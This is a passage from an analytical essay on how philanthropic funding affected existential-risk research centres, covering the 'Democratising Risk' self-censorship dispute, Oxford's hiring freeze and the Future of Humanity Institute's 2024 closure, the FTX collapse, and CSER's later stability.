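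The study is good evidence of how a community comes to think alike, but weaker evidence of how donors influenced its research. Ahmed and colleagues do not examine other communities in depth, so they cannot compare this one with a similar group that had different donors. People who work on AI strategy might have shared jargon and trusted their friends even if the Leverhulme Trust had funded them all.

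AI safety is now far larger, but people still complain that donors steer it. The complaints often concern mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. According to the publication Transformer, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for this work misguided and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a less conspiratorial explanation of why some of their academic colleagues had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

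Myers's results would predict this. People who already study language models can move to interpretability fairly easily, sometimes by doing much the same work under another name. Open Philanthropy had worried about this in FLI's 2015 competition. The article is also slight evidence against censorship by donors, since it criticises a circle of donors that includes Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

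### "Democratising Risk"

The most serious allegation of self-censorship came from two researchers at the centres, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the methods of existential-risk research and the values behind them.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach. They summarise it most clearly in a later version of their paper, a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp 2024), where they say that it dominates the field and defines existential risk as the loss of a very large amount of future value. That definition depends on three ethical views: transhumanism; utilitarianism, which holds that people should produce as much well-being as possible; and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Someone who rejects these views may disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.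 For example, a permanent return to life without industry would be an existential catastrophe for someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in settling other planets, but perhaps not for someone who mainly values freedom or equality.

Cremer and Kemp argued that most people do not hold this combination of views, so it is a poor basis for decisions on behalf of humanity. They also thought it could increase the danger, because people may support extreme measures if almost anything seems justified to protect an enormous future. They pointed to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world found much stronger ways of coordinating, possibly including mass surveillance. They wanted a wider range of people in the field, better methods of assessing complicated risks, and more democratic ways of making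 policy recommendations.

On the day the paper appeared, Cremer described its reception in a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). The published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Many gave useful criticism, but others, often senior scholars, said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some tried to stop its publication, largely for that reason. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

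Cremer complained that researchers believed the warnings, though she wrote that she and her co-author did not know whether the warnings were justified. She did not claim that any funder had threatened them. She proposed breaking up the large funding bodies, making organisations less dependent on technology billionaires, and paying for critical work.

### The replies

Funders soon replied under Cremer's post. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, apologised for the distress and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A grantmaker called Nick, probably Nick Beckstead, wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter said that whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, also offered to support critical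 work.

These promises carry some weight because funders made them publicly and under their own names, but they do little to rule out self-censorship. When a researcher decides not to write a paper, the funder never learns of the idea, so the researcher can't find out how the funder would have reacted.

Other replies concerned the quality of the work. One commenter, Rubi, thought the paper covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments. Cremer and Kemp had asked why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others would be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones, and Rubi thought they should have given the case for doing so. Rubi also wanted them to say how a democracy could represent people not yet born. Another commenter objected that Bostrom had presented mass surveillance as a possible response in a hypothetical world and had discussed its dangers at length. Cremer replied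 that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box on policy implications, so it also mattered how readers would take it.

According to Cremer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped lead CSER, had also called the paper polemical and recommended a narrower focus. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in the discussion that he was on leave and had read only an earlier draft, and that he imagined the paper had improved a great deal since then. Cremer did not name the people who had tried to prevent publication, and academic objections like Ó hÉigeartaigh's are a normal part of reviewing.

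The disagreement over quality makes it harder to settle whether donors shaped the research. Rubi argued that funders should be free to stop supporting people who keep producing poor work, but stressed that this paper was no reason to withdraw anyone's funding. Others answered that it is hard to separate judgements of quality from disagreement with the conclusions. A donor can sincerely apply a high standard and still notice more faults in papers it disagrees with. If several independent donors all turn down the same researcher, that is some evidence of weak work, but a refusal from the only large donor in the field is much harder to interpret.

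A later commenter pointed out that Émile Torres, already a fierce public critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author of the paper. Some of the hostile reviewers may have been reacting to that as well as to the argument or the possible loss of money.

In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists returned to the subject in a post called *Doing EA Better*, part of which they republished separately as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023). They accepted that funders were sincere about welcoming criticism but did not think researchers could rely on this. Grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and the main donors and scholars knew one another well, so a critic might expect one bad impression to spread to every possible funder. The group also reported that *Democratising Risk* had caused significant conflict within CSER for much of 2021. This agrees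 with Cremer's account, but she or people close to her could have been the group's source.

Open Philanthropy does not appear among CSER's known funders up to 2022, so the centre had no large grant from that source to lose. If the warnings affected people there, they were probably thinking about future grants, Tallinn's money or their own careers. FHI, where Cremer worked, clearly depended on Open Philanthropy.

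Later funding records cannot be used to tell whether donors retaliated, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards to both centres had stopped before the paper appeared. Cremer and Kemp did publish under their own names, with their affiliations to FHI and CSER. Their experience is good evidence that people in the field feared losing money and tried to make others act on that fear, but weak evidence that donors would have punished Cremer and Kemp.

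The anonymous group also cited a warning that would have been worth hearing. In a 2022 contest that effective altruists held for criticism of their movement, one entrant warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career and won nothing. Someone else posted well-supported reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried in a comment, but other users heavily downvoted it and its author eventually deleted it.

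## Whether the money made the centres stable

In October 2019 FHI had about 40 staff, and one donor had committed enough money to employ them all. The University of Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Donors can give a research centre an adequate income, but it also needs the power to employ people and a secure place in its university, and the university decides both.

In 2014 FHI had seven weeks of reserves and knew of good candidates it could not afford to hire. By 2021 it had money for new staff but could rarely appoint any.

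### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

The Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at FHI in 2020. Ough dates the freeze to late that year and reports that it came as a shock. It was lifted briefly on the occasions when FHI negotiated an exception. FHI's staff believed the faculty wanted to stifle their work. When Ough sent Oxford detailed questions, the university replied only with a general statement about the closure, so its reasons for the freeze are not public.

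One likely reason is that FHI had grown too fast for the faculty's administrators to keep up. In Sandberg's account, the faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire for FHI even before the freeze. By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

The short contracts that let FHI take chances on unusual people also made the institute easy to shrink. If 40 people held three-year contracts with evenly spaced end dates, and the faculty allowed no replacements or extensions, about 27 would remain after one year, 13 after two and none after three. FHI never lost all its staff, but by June 2022 it had shrunk back to its 2017 size.

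FHI faced other obstacles besides the freeze. Jan Kulveit, who had led its Covid-19 forecasting project, wanted to expand the project to provide medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

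### Money that FHI could not use

FHI's biggest grant, awarded in 2018, did little to make the institute stable, because everything beyond the first £6 million depended on hiring. A freeze on recruitment therefore also cut off income.

Sandberg says that a large part of the award remained unspent, measuring from its maximum, which was about £4 million more than Open Philanthropy had committed by January 2021. Open Philanthropy may never have paid that £4 million. Some of the committed money probably went unspent too, but neither side has published how much, or what happened to it when FHI closed.

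In 2021 Open Philanthropy made the next large grant, giving $3.1 million through the university for FHI's early-career programmes. This grant had a similar problem, because the freeze covered the new research scholars these programmes existed to recruit. The money could still have supported people already at FHI or any new scholars the faculty allowed as exceptions. But a donor that looked only at FHI's accounts would have thought the institute was doing well.

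The reserves FHI built up in 2017 did not help either, because they were meant to cover gaps between grants, and FHI was no longer short of grants.

### Paying through Effective Ventures

Open Philanthropy could still pay for things that did not require a university post. In 2021 it gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures, a British charity that supports effective altruism projects. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* records a grant of £1.5 million to the same charity for offices in December 2022.

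These were two of several payments for offices and running costs at Oxford:

| Purpose | Paid to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A new office for FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and two charities | University of Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism | $776,271 |
| FHI's administration, 2021 | Effective Ventures | $400,000 |
| Offices shared by FHI and others, December 2022 | Effective Ventures | £1,500,000 (about $1.8 million) |
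| The Global Priorities Institute's running costs | Effective Ventures | £2,065,000 (about $2.5 million) |
| Oxford office space, 2024 | Effective Ventures | $500,000 |

The Global Priorities Institute, which like FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, studied how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy also paid the institute's running costs through Effective Ventures, so the arrangement was not just a response to FHI's problems. Effective Ventures handled about $5.2 million of the money in the table.

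Like BERI, Effective Ventures could employ an administrator, rent an office or pay a supplier without using the faculty's accounts. A researcher cost FHI £55,000 a year in 2014, and at that rate $400,000 would have paid for about five people for a year.

But Effective Ventures could not appoint anyone to a university post, extend a researcher's contract, or fully replace FHI's own administrators. When Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's operations, left in June 2022, the faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

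The office grant is also weaker evidence about FHI than its description suggests. Open Philanthropy made it to support office space for FHI, but several other organisations shared the building, and by December 2022 FHI was much smaller than it had been. Counting the whole £1.5 million as FHI's would raise Open Philanthropy's share of the institute's known funding only slightly, from 93.1% to 93.6%.

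FHI's move to Trajan House in 2021 may have worsened its relations with Oxford. FHI had shared its old offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which belonged to the same faculty and had helped FHI in its early years. At Trajan House, on the outskirts of the city, it shared premises with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The move made sense intellectually, but it put FHI's staff among people who agreed with them and further from colleagues who might have defended them to the faculty.

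### The governance team leaves

The Governance of AI Program left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

The organisation did not have to find new donors. Tallinn was funding it again within months, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $441,613 grant in February 2025 for training people in the field. The organisation's staff could now use such grants to hire without asking a philosophy faculty for permission.

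The team chose five people for its first summer fellowship in 2019. GovAI reports that in 2025 a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in London and Washington. It also opened a London office, and alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British government's AI Security Institute.

This is the best available test of whether FHI's trouble was money or its host, because the team kept the same donors but changed employer. The test is imperfect, because demand for advice on AI policy grew enormously after 2021 while demand for most of FHI's other subjects did not grow comparably, and FHI had to carry on without its largest team. Still, it is hard to believe that the team could have grown as it did under the faculty's freeze.

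### The search for another home

FHI's remaining senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed its research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics, but none of these plans went ahead. Many of them valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer. Nobody from that faculty has given its account of what happened.

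In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. In March 2024 one of them, Lewis Hammond, learned of the coming closure when a university IT worker came to ask for his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

The university said very little about why it closed FHI. In its first statement, quoted in a LessWrong discussion titled *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, it called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers and said it expected others at Oxford to continue the work. In a later statement to Ough, it added that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It did not mention the freeze in either statement.

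The only specific explanation for FHI's closure comes from Bostrom, who says Oxford told him that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. The closing notice on FHI's website, "Future of Humanity Institute", attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. In both explanations, administering FHI had become too much trouble, but they differ over whose fault that was.

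### Who was to blame

Faculty bureaucracy was part of the problem. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a new hire because the faculty was too slow. Bostrom thought the faculty's habits came from centuries of replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another, whereas FHI wanted to hire for subjects that had barely existed a few years earlier. Several staff said relations worsened after a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

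But the faculty's rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute worked under the same faculty, in the same building and with some of the same money, and outlived FHI by more than a year. It was also a more conventional academic institute. It lists many papers in peer-reviewed philosophy and economics journals, and a training programme whose economics graduates went on to universities such as Stanford and Chicago, achievements that a philosophy faculty knows how to value. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

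FHI also neglected its relationship with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute did not put enough effort into university politics, and several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would react. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there. The university reproved staff for things like using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. Each offence was trivial, but together they must have made FHI exhausting to deal with.

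These admissions are more credible than FHI's complaints about the faculty, since people who had worked at the institute for years had no obvious reason to invent them. They also suggest that the trouble began well before the freeze, because Ó hÉigeartaigh had left to run CSER by the mid-2010s.

Loose management made the neglect harder to correct. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well-meaning but set FHI back by about a year. The freeze began before the letter, but the habits Cotton-Barratt described probably helped to cause it. Sandberg agrees that FHI outgrew its informal structure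 and "somewhat failed" to replace it.

Later still, on 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He had heard that a critic was about to make the email public. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had contributed to the closure and the university told him it had not.

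The dates mostly support that answer. The freeze had been in place for more than two years when the email appeared. Someone Oxford had consulted in a review of FHI's position says, in an online discussion of the closure, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, that relations were already highly dysfunctional before the controversy. But Bostrom's suspension probably reduced FHI's chances of being rescued. For seven months he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with his staff because that was a matter for the director. The episode must also have lost him some support at Oxford.

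Another participant in that discussion sympathised with Oxford because some of FHI's work had become activism, such as a proposal for a British institute for biological security. This is a weak explanation because, as someone replied, social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, many of them more controversial.

Toby Ord said at FHI's wake that its closure had been "over-determined". That seems right, but some causes mattered more than others. Bad relations with the faculty, for which both sides were responsible, had already crippled FHI by 2022. The email mattered mainly because it came when the institute had few defenders left.

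### Whether reliance on donors weakened FHI

No donor stopped funding FHI before the freeze, and Open Philanthropy was still paying for its offices in December 2022. So FHI did not close because it lost a dominant funder, which is the risk a concentration index measures. Reliance on donors could still have weakened it indirectly.

Philanthropic money left the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with few permanent posts. Oxford could close FHI largely by letting contracts end, which is far easier than dismissing professors who teach its students. Donors had paid for FHI's researchers to be free of teaching duties, so few undergraduates or tutors would notice if they left. But the short contracts were partly FHI's own choice, and a faculty reluctant to appoint senior people from other disciplines might have refused to make the posts permanent however much donors offered.

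Charging donors little for overheads may also have lost FHI goodwill. If FHI still paid the 2014 infrastructure charge of £8,000 for each of its 40 staff in 2019, Oxford received £320,000 a year. At Cambridge's overhead rate for that year, it would have received £2.6 million. The real cost of supporting FHI was probably between the two. The faculty had too few administrators, so it had little reason to welcome an institute that created a lot of work and may have covered little of the cost.

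Open Philanthropy could have offered to pay for more administrators in the faculty. It may have done so, and the faculty might have refused. The $400,000 that Open Philanthropy is known to have given for administration went to Effective Ventures. This money helped FHI work around the faculty but did not help the faculty with its own workload.

FHI also lost a supporter inside the university when its main funder changed. The Oxford Martin School had its own standing at Oxford and wanted the institutes it funded to succeed. After its money ended in 2015, FHI's biggest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American organisation with no vote in the university's decisions. FHI later asked Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the message was poorly received.

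Donors usually apply pressure by threatening to withdraw their money, but this gives them no leverage over a host that already thinks the institute is too big. Even with ten independent outside donors, FHI could still have been unable to hire. It lacked a supporter inside Oxford with enough influence to get the hiring freeze lifted.

### FTX's brief generosity

In the summer of 2022, a new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, seemed likely to reduce the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy. He was planning to give away vast sums, and people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where he was based. Ord was one of the few reluctant to get involved.

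Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to a Reuters report published by MalaysiaNow (2023). Reuters calculated that university-linked projects received more than $13 million, according to CryptoRank's *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cambridge, were awarded more than $100,000 each.

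When FTX collapsed that November, Korbinian Kettnaker, a Cambridge doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science, lost his funding and had to drop out. Some recipients elsewhere tried to pay their grants back, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. The direct damage to the three centres was probably small, because there is no known Future Fund grant to FHI, CSER or CFI, though no total has been published for what Oxford and Cambridge researchers lost or returned. The faculty's ban on fundraising may even have inadvertently helped FHI by making it harder to take money that it might have had to give back.

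### What an endowment might have done

The Uehiro Centre opened in 2003 and, like FHI, studied ethical questions about new technology, but it also had an endowed professorship. An endowed chair gives a department a reason to keep a subject going after the first holder leaves, because the department can't easily spend the money on something else.

Open Philanthropy could have given FHI some of that security through an endowment. At the 4% return assumed earlier, the £9.4 million it committed in 2018 would have yielded £376,000 a year, enough for about five researchers at £77,000 each. An endowment of the full $20 million it gave over five years would have paid for about eight. Instead, FHI had enough money for 40 people for three years.

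It was reasonable for a funder that believed the next decade would be decisive for AI to prefer funding 40 people immediately. FHI also trained many people who now work on the same problems elsewhere, and a group of five or eight would have trained fewer. An endowment also would not have given FHI the power to hire, because the university would still have controlled appointments.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the endowment does not fully explain the Uehiro Centre's better relations with the faculty. Practical ethics is a recognised branch of philosophy, so the faculty would have had less trouble judging the centre's work even if the centre had relied on short grants.

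Large gifts from several donors did not make the Global Priorities Institute permanent. It began in 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It closed in July 2025 without announcing a reason. Its standing in the faculty may have helped it stay open after FHI closed, but it lasted seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen.

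### CSER after 2022

CSER has never had nearly as much money as FHI did. Its second Templeton grant ended in November 2022, and the funding package that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced, built around the Isaac Newton Trust's grant, ran only to 2024. CSER has still lasted longer than FHI did after its funding peaked.

The centre was still active when the Templeton money ran out. The Future of Life Institute says that in 2022 the centre published 24 papers and other works, including widely reported ones on the worst effects of climate change and on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions, and advised the British government and the United Nations. The institute funded the centre, so it naturally emphasises successes.

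The same funder's $1 million grant for Matthew Connelly's post as director should last until about the middle of 2028, so it funds CSER's director for longer than most earlier grants funded its researchers. Over five years, it comes to roughly £155,000 a year, which is plausible for a senior professor with some support. But the post is for a fixed term, and Tallinn co-founded the organisation that gave the money, so CSER's leadership still depends on a small circle of funders.

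CSER's place in the university is much safer than FHI's was. It now belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which aims to combine the humanities with science and engineering, so researchers who are not philosophers are not unusual there. The institute also teaches students. However, it has not said how many of the faculty members it announced in 2025 work mainly on existential risk.

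CSER's funders may have indirectly helped to make it stable. The bids to the Isaac Newton Trust and the Leverhulme Trust both needed the university's backing, so CSER had to persuade people at Cambridge that it was worth having. Open Philanthropy never required FHI to do the same at Oxford. But CSER's founders deserve at least as much credit, because they included a former Master of Trinity and a Cambridge professor of philosophy, who would have had influential friends in the university whoever funded the centre.

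CSER was still one of the institute's centres in 2026. It is unclear what has replaced the grants that ended in 2022 and 2024, or how many CSER researchers have contracts that end later than the director's.
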